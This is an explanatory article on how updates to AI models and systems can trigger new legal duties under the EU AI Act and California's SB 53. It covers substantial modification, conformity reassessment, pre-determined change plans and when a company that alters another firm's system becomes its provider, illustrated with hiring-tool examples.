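# When an AI model update triggers new legal duties: substantial modification and incident reporting under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

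## What do the two laws cover, and what counts as changing a model?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI across most of the economy and applies its strictest rules to the riskiest uses. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it applies only to developers of the very largest models, who must publish certain safety documents and report certain dangerous events.

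Both laws impose duties when a product or model first reaches the public and when it later changes in certain ways. After release, developers often retrain a model, rewrite its instructions, or connect it to other software, and they sometimes put a different model behind the same product name. Some of these changes create new legal duties, but many do not.

### A model and the system around it

An AI model is a trained network. It consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted. An AI system is a product that combines one or more models with prompts, tools, filters and an interface.

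CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, describes a hiring tool that shows the difference between a model and a system. A company licenses a general chat assistant and writes software that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs in a prepared prompt. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. The model is the network that processes the CVs and produces the ranking. The system is the whole tool, including the model, the prompt, the code that sends the CVs and the screen where a recruiter sees the result. The same model may also be drafting marketing emails in another company's product.

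The boundary between a model and a system is less clear than the example suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and finds 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model. It proposes that the model should include only the trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else should belong to the system. It also describes a Chinese criminal case over an app named AlienChat, in which the court blamed the app's developers for obscene output, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had led the model to produce it.

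Neither law clearly distinguishes a model from a system. Article 3 of the EU Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", according to the unofficial copy of the amended Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", according to the copy of its definitions on the legal site Counsel Stack, and the rest of that definition closely follows the EU's definition of an AI system. A Californian lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether a new system prompt changes the "model".

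### What developers change

Four common kinds of update produce new weights. One is further pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Further pretraining resumes this on new data, often to add recent facts or another language, and can change the model's knowledge and abilities quite broadly.

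Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specialised set of data. The hiring company might, for instance, retrain its tool on its last twelve months of applications. CERRE treats this as close to routine maintenance, but says a side effect could be a slight change in how the tool performs across demographic groups.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to shape how a model acts, including when it refuses, how it uses software and how long it keeps trying.

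Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which stays unchanged. The trained model gets new weights, and if its developer started from scratch, it is a new model, even if it is sold as a cheaper version of an old one.

Other updates don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the product puts before whatever the user types, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. New tools change what the system can do. A hiring assistant that could only rank candidates can also reject them once it has access to email. Filters are separate checks on what goes into the model and what comes out, so loosening one can expose behaviour the model was already capable of. Changing an ordinary setting can matter too. In another of CERRE's cases, a personnel department uses the vendor's controls to adjust the scoring weights and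 lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data.

Replacing the model that a product runs on doesn't fit well in either group. The company running the hiring tool may see it as a one-line edit to swap a component, but for an applicant it may amount to a different tool, because a different model now assesses the CV.

Engineers classify model updates by method, but the legal duties mostly do not depend on the method. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act defines *substantial modification*, which depends largely on what the provider planned and assessed in advance. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report when they deploy a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it does not define the phrase. In the EU, a company can also take on new duties without any technical change, by using a general-purpose assistant for something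 the Act lists as high-risk.

### The EU Act's categories

The EU Act applies different tests of change to different categories of AI. The first category, the *high-risk AI system*, depends on how the AI is used. A system can be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The hiring tool is high-risk under this annex. A system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws, if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product, as with some medical devices.

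Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its *provider*, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Before launch, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check by the provider or an outside body that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment covers the system's *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider therefore has some control over the baseline that an authority will later use to judge its changes.

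A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems. The definition applies regardless of how the model is used, except that it excludes models a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

That category includes a stricter tier, the *systemic-risk model*, for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also place a model in the tier if its training compute was below that threshold.

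One product can involve two of these categories. When a firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the model's developer owes the duties for general-purpose models, while the firm will owe the duties for high-risk systems. If the developer updates the model, the hiring tool may change without the firm doing anything.

### SB 53's two tiers of developer

SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model (broadly trained, general in its output, and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can be in the EU's strictest tier but outside the scope of SB 53.

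The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and then 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one whose gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or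 evaluate it.

Large frontier developers must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds may change, since California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend revisions.

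### When the duties begin

The EU Act applies in stages, and in July 2026 the EU changed the dates of some of them. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. According to the recitals to the adopted text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready in time. The amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification.

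| Date | What begins to apply | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | EU AI Act |
| 1 January 2026 | Transparency reports, frontier AI frameworks and incident reports | SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce the general-purpose duties, fines included | EU AI Act |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act |
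| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III uses, such as hiring | EU AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | EU AI Act |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates for the August 2026 start of enforcement and for both high-risk stages. The original Act already had a one-year gap between the first general-purpose duties and the first fines. *Article 113*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows that the chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but Article 101, which sets out fines for their providers, did not.

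In December 2026, a developer that updates a general-purpose or frontier model has to consider duties already in force, while a company that updates a hiring tool is still preparing for rules that start a year later.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the Act's rules start to apply to it also stays outside the Act until its design undergoes "significant changes". According to the recitals, if one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

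### Who enforces the laws, and with what penalties

The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The July amendment extended the AI Office's role in that supervision by giving it exclusive power over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and some systems from police, border and financial bodies, but not for employment. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring tool that an AI developer built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would normally supervise the same tool if a recruitment software firm built it on a licensed model.

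Fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99 sets the same ceiling for breaches of the main high-risk duties and a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The Act's top rate of 7% or €35 million applies to prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Under Article 99, the ceiling for small and medium-sized companies is the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is lower, and the amendment gave similar treatment to slightly larger firms, called "small mid-caps". The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to cooperate, but only for the systems it supervises.

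California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. By comparison, the EU's 3% ceiling comes to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

### Federal law and SB 53

No federal law has displaced SB 53 as of December 2026, though members of Congress have drafted bills that would. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks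 under federal rules. That wording would probably cover much of SB 53.

A Senate draft went further. It would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A federal standard was still a prospect after the November midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but says the new Congress could produce a national rule.

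For now, a developer working in both the EU and California must comply with both laws, and each law raises two questions. The first is whether a change to a model, or to the product around it, creates new duties. The second is whether the developer must report harmful or deceptive behaviour by the model, and to whom, which can come up months after the last change.

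## When does a change to a high-risk AI system require a new conformity assessment in the EU?

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment when someone makes a *substantial modification* to it. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system went on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording.

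The law then treats the modified system as a new one, as CERRE points out, citing recital 128.

### The test, question by question

A provider can work through the definition in this order:

1. Is the system high-risk, and is it already on the market or in service? If not, Article 3(23) doesn't apply.
2. Has the AI system itself changed? If not, there is nothing to assess again.
3. Did the provider foresee or plan this change in the initial conformity assessment, and does the result stay within the limits it assessed? If so, no new assessment is due.
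4. Does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements? If so, the provider must carry out a new assessment.
5. Does the change modify the intended purpose? If so, the provider must carry out a new assessment, even if the system performs exactly as before.

If the answers to questions 4 and 5 are both no, the provider can release the update under the existing assessment.

Whether a change comes after market placement is usually obvious, but live testing can make it unclear. Providers often send a random share of users to an updated version and compare the results. CERRE notes that an authority could see this either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 sets rules for such testing, including a testing plan, registration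 and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that tries a new ranking model on 5% of live job applications shouldn't assume that the trial is exempt.

CERRE suggests that guidance on what counts as a change to the system should cover four layers: the model, the surrounding system (tools, data sources, prompts), the safeguards, and the organisation around it, including human oversight. If a recruiter used to review every rejection and now reviews one in twenty, the software is the same, but human oversight, which is one of the high-risk requirements, has changed. A change in the outside world is not a change to the system. If a different mix of people starts applying for jobs, the tool may become less accurate without being modified, though retraining it in response would be a modification.

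Question 4, whether the change affects compliance with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, is the main source of difficulty. Those requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The definition applies when compliance "is affected", which is a lower threshold than "is breached". Almost any retraining changes accuracy by a fraction of a point, so on a literal reading almost any unplanned retraining would qualify. CERRE proposes a higher threshold, which would be met by new functions that create new or greater risks, or by changes in behaviour that *significantly* affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. That is a sensible reading, but the word "significantly" is not in Article 3(23).

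The definition also does not distinguish between changes that make a system better and changes that make it worse. An unplanned improvement can still affect compliance, because the evidence in the old assessment no longer describes the system in use.

For question 5, the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider has stated. CERRE thinks a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed to be a substantial modification, but finds the law unclear where a provider widens the purpose within a single listed use.

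For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, Article 43 lets the provider do the conformity assessment itself. The provider therefore decides whether its change was substantial and, if so, whether the changed system passes. Outsiders might not review either decision unless a supervisory authority asks.

### Writing future changes into the assessment

Providers can avoid many new assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This rule covers systems that adjust themselves in response to user feedback, for example. CERRE stresses that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

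A tool that engineers retrain every three months may not count as a system that "continues to learn", because Recital 128 describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. The distinction matters less because the general definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whatever the kind of system. But a provider that relies on this definition still has to prove what it foresaw, and the best proof is the written description that Article 43(4) calls for.

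Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(f) requires a detailed description of the pre-determined changes to the system and its performance, together with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. A sentence such as "the model will be retrained periodically" falls well short of this because it does not describe how retraining will affect performance.

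American medical regulation has a more developed version of the same idea. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the US Food and Drug Administration's Predetermined Change Control Plan for software that works as a medical device. The plan specifies which changes the manufacturer expects to make to the model and includes a protocol of methods and controls for making them safely.

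A hiring vendor could use the same structure. Its plan might provide for quarterly retraining on the previous twelve months of applications, for the same jobs and with the same input fields. It would specify the test set, the minimum accuracy overall and for each group of applicants, and the person who approves a release. If a retrained version fell below any minimum, the vendor would keep using the old version.

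How much to include in the plan is a commercial decision as well as a legal one. A broad plan avoids new assessments later, but the provider has to produce evidence now for everything in it.

### Where the test comes from

The Act borrowed the concept from EU product safety law. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, treats a modified product as new when it meets three criteria, which CERRE sets out:

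- The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or, where the rules provide for it, puts it into service.

The AI Act largely kept the first criterion but changed the others. The test is now whether a change affects the system's compliance, rather than whether it increases risk, so a change that makes a system safer can also count. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if only the current user will keep using the modified system.

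The *Blue Guide* isn't binding, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, puts a similar definition of substantial modification into law. That definition focuses on changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk and so call for new protective measures. It will matter more than the AI Act's definition for AI in machinery, because most of the amended Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to AI covered by the Machinery Regulation.

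The closest parallel is in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, which defines "substantial modification" with the same structure as Article 3(23). Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, as CERRE describes it, the main question for a software update is whether it brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The draft lists factors to consider, such as whether the update opens a new route of attack or makes a known attack more likely or more damaging, and gives examples of updates that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission has since published guidance for manufacturers, which it announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

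The method suits AI better than the thresholds do, because a hiring tool can produce unfair results without any breach of security. A vendor could ask whether an update gives the tool a new way to go wrong. For example, if the tool starts analysing video interviews, it could mark applicants down for an accent, which was impossible when it only read CVs.

For medical devices, an EU coordination group has published more concrete guidance, with examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a decision flowchart. CERRE recommends similar lists of examples for AI. The medical-device guidance covers older devices that can stay on the market under their old certificates unless they are significantly changed, so its closest counterpart in the AI Act is Article 111's rule for existing systems.

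### What the provider need not repeat

A substantial modification leads to a full new conformity assessment. CERRE explains that, under the *Blue Guide*, the manufacturer must update the technical documentation to the extent that the modification has an impact, but doesn't have to repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects the modification doesn't affect.

How much of the old evidence a provider can reuse depends on the change. If a provider adds video analysis to a CV-ranking tool, its tests of the CV ranking may still be valid, as long as the ranking works independently of the video score. It will need new evidence on the video data, on bias and on how recruiters oversee the combined result. If the provider replaces the underlying model, little of the old performance evidence will still apply, though its tests of the logging software might. The provider also has to show that the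 change doesn't affect the aspects covered by the old evidence, which is harder for a neural network than for a machine with separate parts.

### A hiring system and four smaller changes

CERRE applies the test to a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor had it assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. Later the retailer also uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates.

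This is the easy case. Recruitment and promotion are separate entries in Annex III, so the purpose has changed. The new data and the video feature may also change how the system performs and what risks it carries. If the initial assessment did not anticipate any of this, CERRE considers a substantial modification likely. (As the retailer made the changes itself, it may also take over the provider's duties.)

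CERRE then describes four smaller changes and mostly leaves them open. The wording of the Act allows some provisional answers.

**More job roles.** The retailer starts using the system, otherwise unchanged, for every job it advertises. Recruitment is still the listed use, but the intended purpose includes the context of use, and the vendor had the system assessed for entry-level retail jobs. If the vendor rewrites its instructions to cover accountants and store managers, it has probably modified the intended purpose, and it also needs evidence that the ranking works for those jobs. If the retailer extends the use on its own, it is hard to identify any change in the system, but the retailer is using it outside the vendor's instructions. There would be no issue if the vendor had specified "all jobs in a retail company" at the start and tested the system for them.

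Periodic retraining on the last twelve months of applications is a pre-determined change if the technical documentation contains a proper plan for it and the results stay within the declared limits. Without a plan, each retraining raises the question of whether it has affected compliance, most likely by shifting accuracy between demographic groups.

**Changed scoring weights.** The vendor built the controls for the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off, so it foresaw that customers would use them. Whether a change counts as ordinary use depends on whether the vendor assessed the settings those controls allow. If the cut-off can range from the top 10% to the top 30% of applicants and the vendor tested both ends, a move from 10% to 20% is ordinary use. If the controls accept any value and the vendor tested only the default, a customer can easily end up with a configuration that nobody has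 assessed.

**A replaced model.** The vendor replaces the system's underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. According to CERRE, the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update. A vendor can plan for a replacement by specifying in advance the tests that any new model must pass. But it can hardly describe the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet, and the new model may differ in ways the old tests don't measure, such as how it treats career gaps. This seems the most likely of the four changes to need a new assessment.

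### When the average holds and one group loses

*A hypothetical example.* A vendor's plan allows quarterly retraining of its hiring tool. The plan declares that the tool will agree with a panel of experienced recruiters about whether a candidate fits the profile in at least 88% of all test cases, and in at least 85% of cases for each age group. After one retraining, the vendor gets these results:

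| Test candidates | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Declared minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 8,500 | 90% | 91% | 85% |
| 50 and over | 1,500 | 88% | 81% | 85% |
| All | 10,000 | 89.7% | 89.5% | 88% |

The tool's overall accuracy has barely changed, with 20 more mistakes than before across 10,000 candidates. But it makes 85 fewer mistakes among younger candidates and 105 more among older ones, and its accuracy for older candidates is now four points below the declared minimum.

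The provider foresaw the retraining but not this result, so the retrained version falls outside the pre-determined change. The result also bears on the requirements for accuracy and data governance. If the provider released this version, there would be a strong case that it had made a substantial modification. The check has to come before release because, if the provider rejects the new version and keeps the old one running, the system on the market hasn't changed and no duty arises.

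If the vendor had declared only the overall figure, it would argue that the result was within its plan. An authority could reply that a plan with no figures for age groups did not determine in advance how performance for those groups might change. The Act doesn't settle that argument, so a careful provider will declare group figures.

The size of the test also matters. With 1,500 older candidates, a measured accuracy of 81% has a 95% margin of error of about two points, so the shortfall is real. With 60, the margin would be about ten points, and the vendor couldn't tell whether the system had met the minimum.

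### Declaring how often retraining fails

Testing a retrained version shows whether that version is good enough, but not how often the retraining process produces a bad one. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) argue in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that developers should report that rate too. They use *recipe* for everything that determines the outcome of training except chance: the base model, the data, the procedure and settings, the software, and the rules for what is randomised. A *checkpoint* is the model that a single run of the recipe produces.

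Researchers fine-tuned nine language models on training sets of four sizes, which gave 36 recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs, and each run trained a detector of false answers. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required score and several did little better than guessing. The recipe's average score lay between these two clusters, and almost no run scored near it. Approving recipes by their average score often let through ones that failed more often than the stated tolerance allowed.

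Developers almost never publish this information. Choi and colleagues sampled 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and read their *model cards*, the documents that describe each model. None of the cards included a failure rate, and only three included results from more than one training run.

The proposed *recipe card* would state a minimum score and the largest acceptable failure rate, and name who chose them. It would also report how many runs the developer made, including discarded ones, and how many missed the minimum. The developer would use these counts to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. If the bound is above the largest acceptable rate, the claim counts as not established. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a failure give an upper bound of 26%, and it takes 59 to bring the bound below 5%.

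The paper is about documentation in general, not the AI Act, but its format suits a pre-determined change well. A vendor could declare a minimum for each group and report how often its retraining process met it. However, fifty-nine runs may not be feasible for a large model, though they are for a small one. New data also makes a new recipe under the paper's definition, so a failure rate measured on last year's applications may not hold for this year's. In the experiments, a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after the researchers adapted it to a related task. A recipe card can therefore support a vendor's plan, but the vendor still has to test every version before release.

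### How strict should the test be?

CERRE wants routine updates to be exempt from new conformity assessments. Developers update AI systems constantly, and if every update risks a new assessment, they have a reason to leave known faults unfixed. For example, a vendor that finds its tool underrates applicants who took parental leave might delay the fix. This argument is good regardless of who benefits, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and such companies would gain from a permissive rule. CERRE states that its members are not responsible for the content.

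The objection to a permissive rule is that updates can greatly change a system without anyone reviewing it again. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment, and some stop trusting it.

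Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only while it keeps its function, its requirements and its level of performance against them. On that view, the hospital system has become a new one, unless the provider determined the changes in advance. This fits Article 3(23) fairly well, and it explains why stable accuracy doesn't settle the question, because the fairness constraints and the explanations are also relevant to the Act's requirements.

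Even changes that are clearly permitted can cause problems for users. A doctor or recruiter learns from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining and shifts in performance between groups can have this effect without triggering a new assessment. Announcing every update would overwhelm users, so they propose announcing only changes that pass a set threshold. This eases the dispute over strictness a little, since a change too small to require a new assessment might still warrant a notice.

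CERRE suggests that the AI Office could consider periodically reviewing whether a series of individually minor updates adds up to a substantial modification.

Suppose the hypothetical hiring tool's accuracy for candidates aged 50 and over starts at 88% and falls by half a point with each monthly update. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one, and investigates only drops of more than one point, would never investigate, even though accuracy would fall to 82% after a year. An annual review would find the problem in month twelve, but a fixed minimum of 85% would block the update in month seven, when accuracy reaches 84.5%. A fixed minimum works faster than the review for anything the provider can measure and has set a minimum for.

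The review is more useful for changes that can't be measured with a single number. Over a year, a vendor might rewrite the tool's prompt, give it access to email, relax a filter and shorten the time recruiters spend on each case. Each change looks modest, but together they could turn a tool that advises recruiters into one that in practice makes the decision. Only someone who compares the whole system with the one originally assessed would notice the shift.

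The definition in Article 3(23) gives some support for that comparison. It refers to "a change" in the singular, which favours judging updates one at a time. But the baseline is the initial conformity assessment, so a provider that always compares an update with the previous version is using the wrong one.

A periodic review would still leave gaps. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others, including one that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The provider recalibrates the risk system under a change plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system, which relies on the old pattern of scores, may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. A review of either system alone could miss the cause. The consequences are also unclear if a review finds that a substantial modification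 happened gradually, because the provider will have been supplying an unassessed system for some time and there may be no date on which the breach began. Reviews would add to providers' costs, as CERRE acknowledges, but they seem worth having as a backstop, especially if a set number of updates could also trigger one.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, but the cut-off date for this exemption was uncertain for part of 2026. The original text set it at 2 August 2026. In June, the law firm Slaughter and May warned that the planned amendment would delay the high-risk rules without moving this date, so systems launched during the delay would not be exempt.

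The final text in July, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, fixed the problem by replacing 2 August 2026 with the date on which Chapter III applies. The wording is slightly imprecise because one part of that chapter, on the bodies that carry out outside assessments, has applied since August 2025. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives the natural reading that the cut-off is the day the main high-risk duties begin, which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

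Timing can therefore decide whether the Act applies to a hiring tool. A tool launched in March 2027 keeps its exemption if the vendor replaces its underlying model that November, but if the vendor waits until January 2028, it will probably have to bring the whole system into compliance. This gives vendors an incentive to make large changes before the deadline and as few as possible afterwards.

Article 111(2) uses the phrase "significant changes in their designs" instead of "substantial modification". Recital 177 of the Act treats the two as equivalent in substance, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise describes the trigger for existing Annex III systems as a substantial modification after 2 December 2027. This equivalence is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act. Without an initial assessment, the provider has no pre-determined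 changes to rely on, so even planned retraining might count as a substantial modification. A provider that wants to keep the exemption would benefit from recording how its system worked and how it was routinely updated just before the cut-off.

### The Commission's missing guidelines

The European Commission has promised to clarify some of this in guidelines on substantial modification, which its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists among documents due during 2026. It appears not to have published a draft by early December.

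Related guidance has been slow too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*, reported that the AI Office would issue separate guidance on which systems are high-risk and on how the duties apply. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, more than three months after they were due. According to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on the duties will come later.

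The classification draft helps determine a system's intended purpose. As Slaughter and May explain, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses will be taken to intend those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A provider comparing an updated system with the purpose that was assessed should therefore check the sales material as well as the technical file.

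Technical standards could also help, because a system that conforms to the EU's official harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, has appeared since the July amendment, and the rest are still in development. A hiring vendor preparing for December 2027 may have to write its plan for future changes before it knows how the Commission interprets "substantial modification".

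## When does altering another company's system or model bring its provider's duties?

Companies often change AI products that others built, such as when a retailer reconfigures a hiring tool it bought or a software firm fine-tunes another company's model. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the EU AI Act determines when the company making the change becomes the provider. The Act has no such article for general-purpose models, so companies rely on two recitals and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

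The two tests are independent. A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without becoming the provider of the model inside it, and this outcome is much more likely in practice.

### Three routes for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an official copy of the article as amended in July 2026, makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider if it does any of the following:

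- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The company must then meet all of a provider's duties under Article 16. According to the European Commission's online FAQ on the Act, these include a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity, the CE marking, registration in an EU database, a quality management system and keeping documentation for ten years.

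A company that rebrands a system becomes its provider even if the software is identical, as when a recruitment agency sells a vendor's hiring tool under its own name. Rebranding is the only route to provider status for which Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently. A company that modifies or repurposes a system can pay someone to help with the work, but it remains the provider.

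The second route uses the Act's definition of substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. The retailer that added promotion decisions and video analysis to a tool assessed for ranking job applicants would therefore probably become the provider of the altered tool. The new-purpose route would not apply, even though the purpose changed, because it covers only systems that were not yet high-risk.

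The vendor then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". If 200 other retailers use the unmodified version, the vendor is still the provider for all of them.

Article 25(3) has a separate rule for AI safety components of some regulated products. A manufacturer that builds another firm's high-risk AI component into its product and sells the two together under its own name counts as the component's provider.

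### A general assistant that becomes a hiring tool

The CV-ranking tool built on a general chat assistant is an example of the new-purpose route. The assistant's developer has not put it on the market as a high-risk system, and the company that builds the tool does not change the model's weights. CERRE concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a purpose listed in Annex III, recruitment.

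Its other variants are harder. In one, a company licenses the assistant for all its employees, including HR. HR staff screen and rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Nobody has built a hiring tool or decided to use AI in recruitment. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

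The European Commission says that an employer who gives staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the provider of that model. The employer may still have turned the assistant into a high-risk *system*, though. Article 6(3) of the Act may help, since it lets a provider classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work. A CV summary fits that description fairly well, but a table that compares candidates is closer to an evaluation, especially if the recruiter reads the table instead of the CVs.

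The employer would have a weaker case if it turned the habit into a procedure. Suppose the head of HR circulates a standard prompt telling the assistant to score every CV from 1 to 10, and tells staff to interview anyone who scores above 7. The company has written no software, but it has given the assistant much the same job as the CV-ranking tool.

CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. That worry is fair, but an applicant who loses an interview because of a faulty comparison is harmed just as much when the employer used the assistant informally. A written rule on what HR staff may ask the assistant to do would at least show what purpose the employer had given it.

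In a university variant of the HR example, teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. Education is also a listed area. The case for treating this use as high-risk seems weaker because the assistant never sees a student's work, but an error in a sample solution could lower the marks of a whole class.

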